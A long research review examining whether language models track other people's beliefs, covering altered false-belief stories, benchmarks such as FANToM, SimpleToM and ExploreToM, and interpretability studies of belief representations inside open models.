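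In every row, the wrong word is more probable after the explicit cue. This fits the evidence from open models that verbs such as "think" make a model more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, whatever the character has seen.

Some of the eight stories are better tests than others. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it holds either food, so neither word is right. Ullman allows for this by requiring only that she not believe it holds chocolate. The story about Mark's phone call still includes the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader might take to mean that he doesn't know about the move.

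Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. The comparison is less fair if an altered story needs a skill that the original did not and that the model lacks. Ullman says that the failure on stories where cats sit on boxes might come from a poor grasp of scenes or spatial relations.

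### Larger sets of altered stories

Ullman tested one model on two stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models from Google, OpenAI and AI21 Labs on six collections of questions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. The table compares the best model on each collection with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

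| Collection | Best score | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour of moving shapes | 96% (Flan-T5-xxl) | 52% |
| SocialIQA, everyday situations | 79% (GPT-4) | 36% |
| ToMi, computer-generated stories | 70% (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) | 56% |
| Inferences from verbs such as "know" and "think" | 63% (several models) | 63% |
| Faux pas, all questions on a story right | 27% (GPT-4) | 30% |
| Altered false-belief stories | 79% (davinci-003) | not given |

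Five of the models were different sizes of Flan-T5, an open Google model. On the moving shapes, their scores rose from 58% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. On inferences from verbs, their scores ranged from 44% to 61% with no clear trend by size, and none of the five models beat the rule.

The last collection has 183 stories, made up of Kosinski's 40 originals, true-belief versions, and alterations modelled on Ullman's. The models chose between options instead of completing a sentence. For stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the false-belief questions correctly, and 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object sat on them instead of in them.

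An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. On questions about the person who moved the object, the score fell from 93.8% for davinci-002 to 68.8% for GPT-4. The alterations averaged only about 13 stories each, but falls from around 70% to zero are too large to dismiss as chance.

The older model may not have understood transparency any better. In all of these alterations, the right answer is where the object really is, so a model that tends to name the real location scores well without tracking beliefs. GPT-4 may have acquired a stronger preference for the original location, as the larger OLMo 2 models did, which would raise scores on the classic stories and lower them on the alterations. This preference can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 changed its answer when somebody told the character about the move.

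Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a preference could come from ordinary writing. People seldom mention the obvious, and a story in which someone looks for a cat and finds it where they expected is dull. A model trained on human text may therefore predict surprises. Instruction training might add to this by teaching the model to treat every detail in a question as important, even an irrelevant label.

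They also describe a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT predicted that Natalie would look in box A and explained that she had not seen the move. The story never says that she left, so ChatGPT seems to have added that detail from the Sally-Anne story.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from results like these that models lack robust theory of mind, and the evidence supports this for the models they tested. They also propose that a model that fails even one theory of mind task doesn't have the ability in general. That standard seems too strict, since many people would fail it too.

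They also object that nobody can test whether theory of mind emerged spontaneously in a model unless they can see its training text, which may have included the tests or descriptions of them. They checked for this with SocialIQA by comparing scores on the public questions with scores on a secret set. They found no significant difference, but they note that models could still have learned from similar examples. The objection holds for GPT-4 but is weaker for OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training text.

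### What Kosinski's controls answer

Kosinski's later true-belief controls are good evidence against the claim that models always assume the character is wrong. When Sam had looked inside the bag, or her cousin had told her what it held, GPT-4 usually changed its answer correctly.

Kosinski's controls don't cover transparent containers, though. He states that Sam sees or hears the truth, whereas Ullman states only that the bag is transparent and leaves the reader to infer that Sam sees the popcorn. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-4 similarly scored high when somebody told the character the truth and zero when the character only had to look. GPT-4 could therefore have been fairly good at using explicit statements about what a character knew, but bad at working out what a character would notice.

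### Repairing the transparent-container story

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested which inference was missing. They took 14 stories about transparent, mislabelled containers and spelled out one inference at a time. In their example, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam", and Anna is delighted to find it. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They collected 20 answers per story, or 280 for each version. Guessing would score 50%.

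| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
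| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The last two versions test other explanations for the 90% score. In one, Anna recognises what the label says. This story is equally long and has just as much text between the word "jam" and the question, but GPT-4 scored only 27%. In the other, Anna visualises what is inside, which also draws attention to her mind, and GPT-4 scored 56%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the statement that Anna recognised the contents.

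*Understanding Large Language Models* cites this experiment as evidence that many errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the world and not from a failure to represent beliefs. On its account, a model that has never encountered a transparent bag has difficulty inferring that people can see what is in it. But the table shows that telling GPT-4 that people can see into the bag made no difference. GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at something knows what it is. Pi and colleagues call inferences of this kind "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind", so correcting the error by supplying the inference doesn't show that GPT-4's theory of mind was intact.

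The repaired story is also much easier. Stating that Anna recognises what is inside almost gives away her belief, so the model only has to infer what she likes from what she knows. Still, a model that only matched beliefs to labels would have failed this version too. GPT-4 answered correctly nine times out of ten, so it was doing more than that.

Hu and colleagues raise the more general concern that altered stories often demand reasoning unrelated to minds, and so no longer test theory of mind alone. This is a good reason to doubt that failures on the stories involving cats on boxes show a lack of theory of mind. It applies less to failures on the transparent container story, because knowing what others can see is part of understanding what they believe.

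### Whether people fail the same stories

The alterations are supposed to be trivial for people, but Ullman reported no human scores, and the people Strachan and colleagues tested failed half of such alterations. Pi and colleagues note that people did relatively badly when the container was transparent.

A model's failure on that story is therefore poor evidence that it does worse than people. But people might fail for a different reason. Someone filling in an online questionnaire may skim past the word "transparent", and inattentive participants greatly lowered the human score in the study by Trott and colleagues. A model doesn't skim like this, and the version that says anyone can see inside the container makes the point hard to miss. Giving attentive people the same series of repaired stories would show whether they also fail to infer that someone who can see the contents will recognise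 them.

### Conversations that some speakers miss

Altered stories still resemble the originals, but *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests the same kind of reasoning in a different format, with about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. After Kailey returns, a model is asked what breed she would think the dog is, and the right answer is that she doesn't know.

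The wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model can't succeed by repeating what it has read. Each piece of missed information also comes with several kinds of questions:

- what Kailey believes, both in the model's own words and as a choice between two answers
- who could answer a question about the dog, as a list and as a yes or no for each person
- who knows a stated fact about the dog, again as a list and as a yes or no for each person

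These questions all depend on who heard what, so a model that tracks this should get all of them right. Kim and colleagues count how often a model answers the whole set correctly, leaving out the question it answers in its own words. People did so for 87.5% of sets. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, did so for 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, although OpenAI sold it under the same version name both times.

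The comparison exaggerates the gap between GPT-4 and the human volunteers because the volunteers answered fewer questions per set. Judging by the number of questions in the collection, a model has to get about 12 answers right per set. The volunteers, computer science students who did 32 sets between them, skipped the yes-or-no questions and so gave only about four answers per set. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4's score of 26.6% would mean that it answered about 90% of individual questions correctly, and the human score would mean about 97%.

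GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it understood the conversations inconsistently. In October 2023, without step-by-step reasoning, it correctly answered 63% of questions about beliefs about other people's beliefs, but only 49% of questions about simple beliefs. The first kind should be harder for a reader who works out beliefs about beliefs from simple beliefs. When models listed who knew a piece of information, they wrongly included people who had missed it more often than they left out people who had heard it, so they failed to keep what was said in the conversation separate from what absent people knew.

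Kim and colleagues also trained a version of Flan-T5 on part of the collection. It reached human scores on individual kinds of questions but answered every question in a set correctly only 53.7% of the time. Rewarding correct answers about beliefs produced similarly narrow gains. They conclude that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner" in language models. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4, which was usually right about whether a given person had heard a given fact.

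### Using a belief to predict behaviour

Models may be able to name a belief without using it to predict what people will do. SimpleToM, introduced by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tests this with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

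1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "think", so a correct answer depends on the unstated fact that nobody can see into a closed can. Other stories involve hidden faults in second-hand goods, locked phones or things that happen out of customers' sight in restaurants. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept only those that three human judges all found valid.

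Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table includes models that the researchers added in later revisions.

| Model and release date | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
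| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly all the models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould. Most were much worse at predicting that she would pay, and worse still at judging that paying was reasonable. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on all three questions, but worse than the older o1-preview on the last two.

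The two Llama models allow a rare comparison by size, since the larger has about 50 times as many parameters. The larger model did better on awareness and behaviour. On judgment, the smaller model scored near chance and the larger scored 10%, because it almost always called Mary's purchase unreasonable. Apparently the larger model was better at noticing that mouldy chips are bad, and it judged Mary by what the reader knows.

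The high awareness scores need some caution. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and there are no true-belief controls to catch a model that always answers "no". Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 91.8% right on awareness, while the 3B version got 62.1%. The 1B model predicted behaviour correctly only 22.1% of the time, so it probably had a habit of answering "no". Part of the gap between identifying a belief and using it may come from an awareness question that is too easy.

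Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%, but did not eliminate its errors. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with the toolbox. GPT-4o went through the story step by step and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, because it reasoned about what to do around a snake without considering whether the neighbour knew about it.

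Reminding the models of their own answers about awareness helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment, so it could evidently take Mary's ignorance into account once reminded of it. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment, so overlooking Mary's ignorance doesn't explain all of its errors.

Post-training may also play a part. Companies train chatbots to warn users about danger, and a question about mouldy food or a venomous snake can prompt a warning. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training explains why models predicted behaviour unusually well in stories about health products. In other stories, it could make predictions worse if it leads a model to recommend the safe action instead of predicting the likely one. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since paying for mouldy chips is reasonable for Mary,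 who doesn't know about the mould, but not for a reader who does. Stories with harmless secrets, such as a gift hidden in a toolbox, would help distinguish these explanations from a failure to use characters' beliefs.

Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same problem as SimpleToM. In that study, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track beliefs but had difficulty choosing actions based on them.

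### Stories that a search picks because models fail them

Ullman worried that any published set of alterations would soon end up in training data. A program can avoid this by writing new stories for each test. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, called ExploreToM. It builds stories from simple events in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects, salt an apple, chat or pass on news. A witness may also watch in secret, or get distracted and miss something that others assume they saw. After each event, the program updates a record of what each character knows, so it can work out the right answers without a language model.

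The program then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It scores each unfinished story *s* by

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g*(*s*) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly so far. The term *h*(*s*) adds up to 0.1 if the story seems unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of characters. The search favours the stories with the lowest scores, adds three more events and tests the model again.

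The paper's best-known figures are accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B, measured in 2024. Each is the model's worst result across 18 types of stories, and the search had picked those stories because the model failed on them. On a random sample of 1,000 questions from all types, GPT-4o got 61% right on stories found by testing GPT-4o, and 68% and 74% on stories found with two other models. The low figures show that the program can find weaknesses, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on an ordinary story.

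The models did worse on questions that every character would answer the same way than on questions where the answer depends on whose belief is being asked about. GPT-4o got 37% of the first kind right and 58% of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The first kind only requires following the events, so much of the models' trouble with these stories was in keeping track of the situation, not in telling one person's beliefs from another's. Human performance can't be the explanation, since a person who checked 100 answers agreed with the program on 99.

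Sclar and colleagues also used the program to measure how often a story requires theory of mind. They generated 1,000 stories at random for each of several combinations of people and object movements. In at least 78% of them, every question had the same answer no matter which character it was about. They suggest that much of the text models learn from, such as news articles, is similar. This supports the concern that next-word prediction rarely rewards belief tracking. But human authors often build a plot around somebody's mistake, so these figures probably understate how useful belief tracking is in fiction.

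Training on such stories did help. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 80,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on HiToM, the collection about nested beliefs. It improved less on OpenToM and on BigToM, another collection of stories, and its accuracy on FANToM's whole sets stayed near zero. Sarangi and Salam had found that training on ExploreToM slightly lowered HiToM scores, but they used only 900 examples and a different training method. More varied training may produce broader gains, though the two largest gains were on ToMi and HiToM, which also consist of computer-generated stories about moved objects.

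### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's questions, GPT-4's scores on FANToM and GPT-4o's on ExploreToM date from 2023 and 2024, and later models could well do much better. The SimpleToM results are the most recent, and they show that in August 2025 GPT-5 still had a large gap between saying what a character knew and predicting what she would do. GPT-5 failed on many of SimpleToM's stories even though they had been public since 2024 and it might have been trained on them. On nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, answered about 75% of HiToM's questions correctly.

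Newer models didn't improve steadily, either. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did best on SimpleToM, ahead of later models from OpenAI. This is evidence against the idea that more scale alone fixes the problem. However, companies rarely disclose the sizes of these models, and differences in post-training may explain the ranking. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

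Ullman's alterations can no longer settle the question, because current models may have seen them in training. He apologised in a footnote for "shooting future researchers in the foot" by publishing them, and papers and articles have since repeated the transparent bag example many times. Hu and colleagues describe a wider problem they call "training away", in which companies keep updating their models with new test items, so scores rise while the underlying method may stay the same. A current model that answers "popcorn" may have learned to track what Sam sees, or only that bags in such stories are sometimes transparent.

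The responses described in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* give some support to both possibilities. Some take the character's point of view, which should help with any alteration, while one just repeats the usual lesson about misleading labels.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new alterations after a model's training cutoff and comparing its accuracy on these with its accuracy on the published ones. The new stories would need to reverse the answer in ways that earlier papers never used, so Sam might smell the popcorn or hear it rattle. If a model had only learned the published alterations, it would do well on stories with transparent bags and badly on the new ones. Attentive people should take the same test, and each story should have a version that states outright what Sam has noticed, so that researchers don't mistake a failure to connect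 smell with popcorn for a failure to track her belief.

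## What has been found inside the models

A model could reach a correct answer in many ways, so some researchers record what happens inside it while it reads a story. They need open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect and change.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called its activity here, which each layer updates and passes on. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next word from the activity of the last token, so any information it uses to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" has to be in the activity of "is".

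### What the methods can prove

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activity on many stories and label each story with the fact that interests them. The usual probe calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where **x** is the activity, **w** and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe is right about new stories, the activity contains the information. That doesn't show that the model uses it. An X-ray of a child's hand reveals roughly how old the child is, but the hand makes no use of this information.

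Researchers test whether a piece of the model's internal activity affects its answer by changing that activity. They either replace it with activity from a different story (patching) or add a fixed list of numbers to it (steering). If the answer changes as predicted, the activity can influence the answer. But the model may not normally rely on it, because the change can push the network into a state that no real text would produce.

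Ablation means removing a piece of a model and checking whether the model's ordinary answers get worse. If they do, the model relies on that piece, though perhaps for something more basic than tracking beliefs, such as following word order. A good study therefore also removes random pieces of the same size and tests unrelated abilities.

### Reading beliefs from attention heads

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) probed two post-trained models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, using stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded each attention head's activity at the last token. For every head, they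 trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor believed it.

In Mistral, many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true, which the researchers treat as the model's own belief. Most heads did no better than chance (about 50%) on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers was right more than 80% of the time.

A score above 75% suggests that the model had already combined two facts: whether Noor saw the swap, and whether the statement names the new milk. Noor believes the statement if both are true or if neither is. A probe of this kind adds up weighted evidence, so it can't compute "both or neither". If a head recorded the two facts only separately, the probe would be right in at most three of the four possible cases. But the crude rule that people who missed a change expect the old state of affairs would produce the same combination,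 so the score doesn't show a general grasp of belief.

Zhu and colleagues then trained another probe to recognise all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed. They used it to steer the models, pushing the most informative heads towards "Noor believes it, but it is false". The table compares this with pushing the same heads in random directions.

| Model and question | True-belief accuracy, random → belief direction | False-belief accuracy, random → belief direction |
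|---|---|---|
| Mistral, what the character believes | 97% → 85% | 33% → 66% |
| Mistral, what the character will do | 92% → 88% | 29% → 41% |
| Mistral, belief inferred from an action | 91% → 61% | 19% → 44% |
| DeepSeek, what the character believes | 72% → 63% | 49% → 74% |
| DeepSeek, what the character will do | 76% → 75% | 47% → 60% |
| DeepSeek, belief inferred from an action | 65% → 54% | 49% → 66% |

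In every row, false-belief accuracy rose and true-belief accuracy fell. Steering would have this effect if it mainly made the models more likely to choose whatever is untrue in the story, and the chosen direction favours untrue statements by design. Some of the drop in true-belief accuracy also came from answers in an unusable format. But the average of the two accuracies rose by 3 to 10.5 percentage points in five of the six rows, so the models may also have become somewhat better at distinguishing the two kinds of story.

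Steering Mistral towards "Noor believes it", regardless of whether it is true, had almost no effect. The model's false-belief accuracy on the first kind of question was 30% with steering and 33% without. A probe could read Noor's belief from these heads, but strengthening that signal didn't make the model use it. The researchers suspect that a stronger signal about the facts overrides it.

They also applied the direction found with questions about what a character believes to the other two kinds of question. Compared with a random direction, it raised false-belief accuracy by 9 to 16 points and lowered true-belief accuracy by 1 to 17. The direction therefore transfers to other kinds of question, but all the stories were built from the same template. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also separate beliefs in a model that processes video, and repeats the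 probing on a second set of questions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes evidence that belief representations improve with model size and instruction tuning, the probing result most directly relevant to scale. But a probe's accuracy can rise with size for other reasons. Larger models usually represent each token with more numbers, which gives a probe more information to use, and they follow the events of a story better. The evidence would be more convincing if probes for beliefs improved more with size than probes for plain facts did.

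According to Steele and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that the facts of a story become readable in a model's earliest layers, and the character's belief only at intermediate depth. This order makes sense if the model works out the belief from the facts, but it would also arise if beliefs were harder to read.

### How a model ties people to things

A probe finds information at one point in a network. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to trace how information moves through the network all the way from the story to the answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. If it is instead asked what Bob believes the cup contains, and Bob couldn't see Carla fill it, the right answer is "unknown".

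In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found the following steps:

1. **Marking order.** The activity at "Bob" and "bottle" carries marks meaning "first character" and "first object". "Carla" and "cup" carry the marks for second. These marks have their effect in layers 20 to 34.
2. **Binding.** In layers 33 to 38, the word "beer" carries copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle, along with a mark of its own meaning "first content".
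3. **Finding the right content.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their marks reach the last token too. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "beer" and bring back the mark "first content".
4. **Finding the word.** The last token holds this mark in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to look back again and fetch the word "beer".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Both depend on how attention works. The attention that token *t* pays to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

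exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ₛ / √*d*)

where the model calculates **q**ₜ from the activity of the later token and **k**ₛ from that of the earlier one, and *d* is the length of both lists. Matching marks make the exponent large. If it were 6 for "beer" and 1 for "coffee", for example, "beer" would receive about 150 times as much attention.

One experiment supports this account especially well. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, which comes first. When the researchers copied the last token's activity from the second story into the original after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases they tested. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong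 answer to both questions. At those layers, the last token evidently held "the first drink" and not yet the name of a drink.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that this method suits a model that processes a story before the question, because the model can store the marks next to the words and do the rest of the work when the question comes.

### What changes when one character can see another

Some of the stories add "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." In these stories, Bob knows about the coffee, so the answer to the question about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

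To find out how, the researchers patched in activity from stories in which one character could see the other. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, patching the question alone worked after layer 31, and patching both worked from layer 10 onwards. They conclude that the visibility sentence creates its own mark, which the model later uses at the question to retrieve something about Carla. They speculate that the model retrieves her mark as second character, which would let it search for contents tied to her as well as to Bob.

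The researchers found the same steps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which they see as strong evidence of a systematic solution. The solution does seem systematic for these stories, but the stories leave out much of what makes theory of mind difficult. The prompt gives the model the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or observing an action. No object is changed twice, so a character may not know what is in a cup but never has a false belief about it.

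BigToM's stories do contain false beliefs, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to go through similar steps there, but it stored the marks in different subspaces (sets of directions within the activity). Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because BigToM allowed fewer of the experiments. With three characters, three objects and three contents, all three models could still answer when no character saw another, but none was reliable when some characters could see others. Binding extended to a third character more easily than the step that accounts for what characters see.

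The accuracy of other models on the two-character stories gives some evidence about scale:

| Model | Nobody sees anybody | The story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 32B, instruction-tuned | 81% | 68% |
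| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 35% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 92% |

The larger model did better in every like-for-like comparison. Instruction tuning also greatly improved Qwen's results, but the prompt is mostly written instructions, which gives a model trained to follow instructions an advantage. Prakash and colleagues looked for the mechanism only in models that got more than 80% right in both conditions. The smaller models might lack the mechanism, or they might have it and fail for another reason.

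### A slot for the value and a router for the question

The July 2026 paper by Steele and colleagues examines where a model keeps a person's belief separate from the facts. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in either order, and then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

The paper used a search procedure to find small subspaces where swapping the model's activations between two texts transfers the answer from one to the other. It found two separate components. The *value slot* holds the colour that someone attributes to the cup. The *router* acts at the end of the question and selects whether the model reports the colour Anna attributes to the cup or its real colour. The paper reports both components in Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 7B.

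The slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. A slot found with questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in the three main models, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. Yet in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activity at the colour words distinguished perfectly between colours from the sentence about belief and colours from the one about reality.

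To test whether the router carries a specific colour, the researchers inserted router activity from an unrelated text. For example, a model that has read that a cup is red, but that Anna believes it is blue, would normally complete "The cup is" with "red". The researchers inserted router activity at the end of this sentence from a text in which someone believes a hat is green. If the activity carried a colour, the model would answer "green", but it answered with Anna's colour, blue, in every case. Router activity from a statement about reality had the opposite effect, making the model answer questions about belief with the real colour.

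The routers for belief and reality are largely separate. Using one for the other's job achieved at most 28% of the effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo 2. They also removed each router from models that were otherwise running normally. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero without the belief router, and accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2% without the reality router. Removing the other router, or a random subspace of the same size, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is the clearest ablation result on beliefs because it shows that the model depends on the component in ordinary use and that removing an equal amount elsewhere has little effect.

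One control failed. Inserting the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes made Qwen answer incorrectly. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the slightly unnatural activity that the insertion creates.

The main test is also ambiguous. Anna's colour always differs from the real one, and the story mentions only two colours, so a "belief router" could be selecting whichever colour isn't real. In one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers used a three-colour story to study what one character thinks another believes. They found separate routers for the simple and the nested belief, which that rule can't easily explain. It would help to repeat the experiment in other models with two characters who hold different false beliefs.

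### Beliefs stated and beliefs worked out

These stories state what Anna believes, but in a false-belief task the reader has to infer it. Steele and colleagues therefore compared stated beliefs with their painted-cup story, in which Carol sees only one of the two painters.

The models stored stated and inferred beliefs in much the same slot. In the base models, a slot found with one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on answers about the other. But only the inferred beliefs depended on what the character saw. Changing which painter she saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about an inferred belief in 99% of cases. When the story stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she saw hardly ever changed the answer. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model infers an unstated belief using the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe, and then stores it in the slot.

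The two stages can be far apart, as they are in OLMo 2 7B. The model has a working slot and router, yet at the end of its main training it failed almost every false-belief passage that ended with an action verb. It had a way to keep a known belief separate from the facts, so it must have lacked something else.

This work also helps separate the effects of next-word prediction from those of post-training. Base models already have the slot and the routers, although they needed four solved examples to answer the questions about belief and reality reliably. The slot in an instruction-tuned Qwen model matched the one in its base version about as closely as repeated measurements of a single model matched each other. Post-training therefore seems to use mechanisms the base model already has. The separation is slightly less clear for OLMo 2 because the later part of its base training includes FLAN,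 a collection assembled for instruction tuning, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues note.

The gap between 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on the painted-cup test is also less clear when the models are given solved examples. After four examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 87% right regardless of the order of the painters. On the harder questions, where belief conflicts with reality, solved examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 95%, but the smaller model learned a strategy that depended on word order. Size seems to matter more for retaining two conflicting colours than for tracking who saw what.

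### The "think" vector and the sensitive parameters

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the word "thinks" makes models predict a mistaken belief, then looked for the cause inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differ only in whether the last sentence says "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". For each pair, they subtracted the model's activity at the last token of the "goes to get" passage from its activity at the last token of the "thinks" passage, and they averaged these differences to get a "think" vector. For each of the 12 scenarios, they calculated the vector from the other 11 to avoid leaking information about that scenario.

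Adding or subtracting the vector had the largest effects in layers 10 to 12:

| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True belief, action verb | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little effect | accuracy rises |

Most of these results fit a simple account in which the vector pushes the model towards the object's original location. The exception is the false-belief passages with "thinks", where adding the vector should have helped or done nothing. The researchers think that adding more of the same signal may be disruptive when the sentence already contains "thinks".

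They describe the vector as the causal driver of the model's behaviour on these passages, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They compared steering only with no steering, so it isn't clear how much a random vector of the same size would have changed the model's answers. The two sentences also differ in more than their reference to a mind. One describes where something is and the other describes fetching it, and the vector contains that difference too. Even so, a random vector seems unlikely to raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones when added, and do the reverse when subtracted. The experiment is good evidence that a verb can shift the model's answer independently of what the character saw.

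According to Steele and colleagues, Yuheng Wu and colleagues (2025) identified an extremely sparse set of parameters whose disturbance damages performance on theory of mind tests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe these as subnetworks that seem to have specialised in false-belief reasoning. Lower scores alone wouldn't show specialisation, because they could be a side effect of the model losing its ability to follow word order or keep track of objects. One would also need to show that those abilities survive and that disturbing random sets of parameters of the same size does no harm.

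### Belief, binding or a habit with verbs

Most of the mechanisms that Prakash and colleagues found would be useful for processing any text about several people and things. A model has to keep track of which drink is in which container whether or not anyone has a belief about it. Andreas describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which a probe could read from a model's activity whether a beaker was full. When the researchers edited the activity to represent the beaker as empty, the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. Prakash and colleagues also cite a transformer trained on symbolic programs, which learned to track variables in three phases, moving from shallow rules to a systematic method. The programs don't describe people, so a network can learn binding without reading anything about minds.

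The router seems closer to being specific to belief, but it may be more general too. Steele and colleagues say that their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), finds the same slot and a shared router when a sentence describes a picture, another time or a situation that never happened. If so, the router selects among sources, and "according to Anna" is one source alongside "in the painting" and "last year". This needn't count against the models, because de Villiers gives grammar a similarly general role in children.

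The step from what someone perceives to what she believes would be specific to minds, but the evidence for it is thinner. The stories say outright that Bob can observe Carla or that the third person sees one of the painters, so the model never has to work out what someone would notice. GPT-4 failed to do this with transparent containers. A useful control would replace "Bob can observe Carla's actions" with a relation that involves no mind, such as a camera that records what Carla does, and ask what is on the recording. If patching showed the same lookback, the mechanism would be a way of passing information along that models also use for people who see things.

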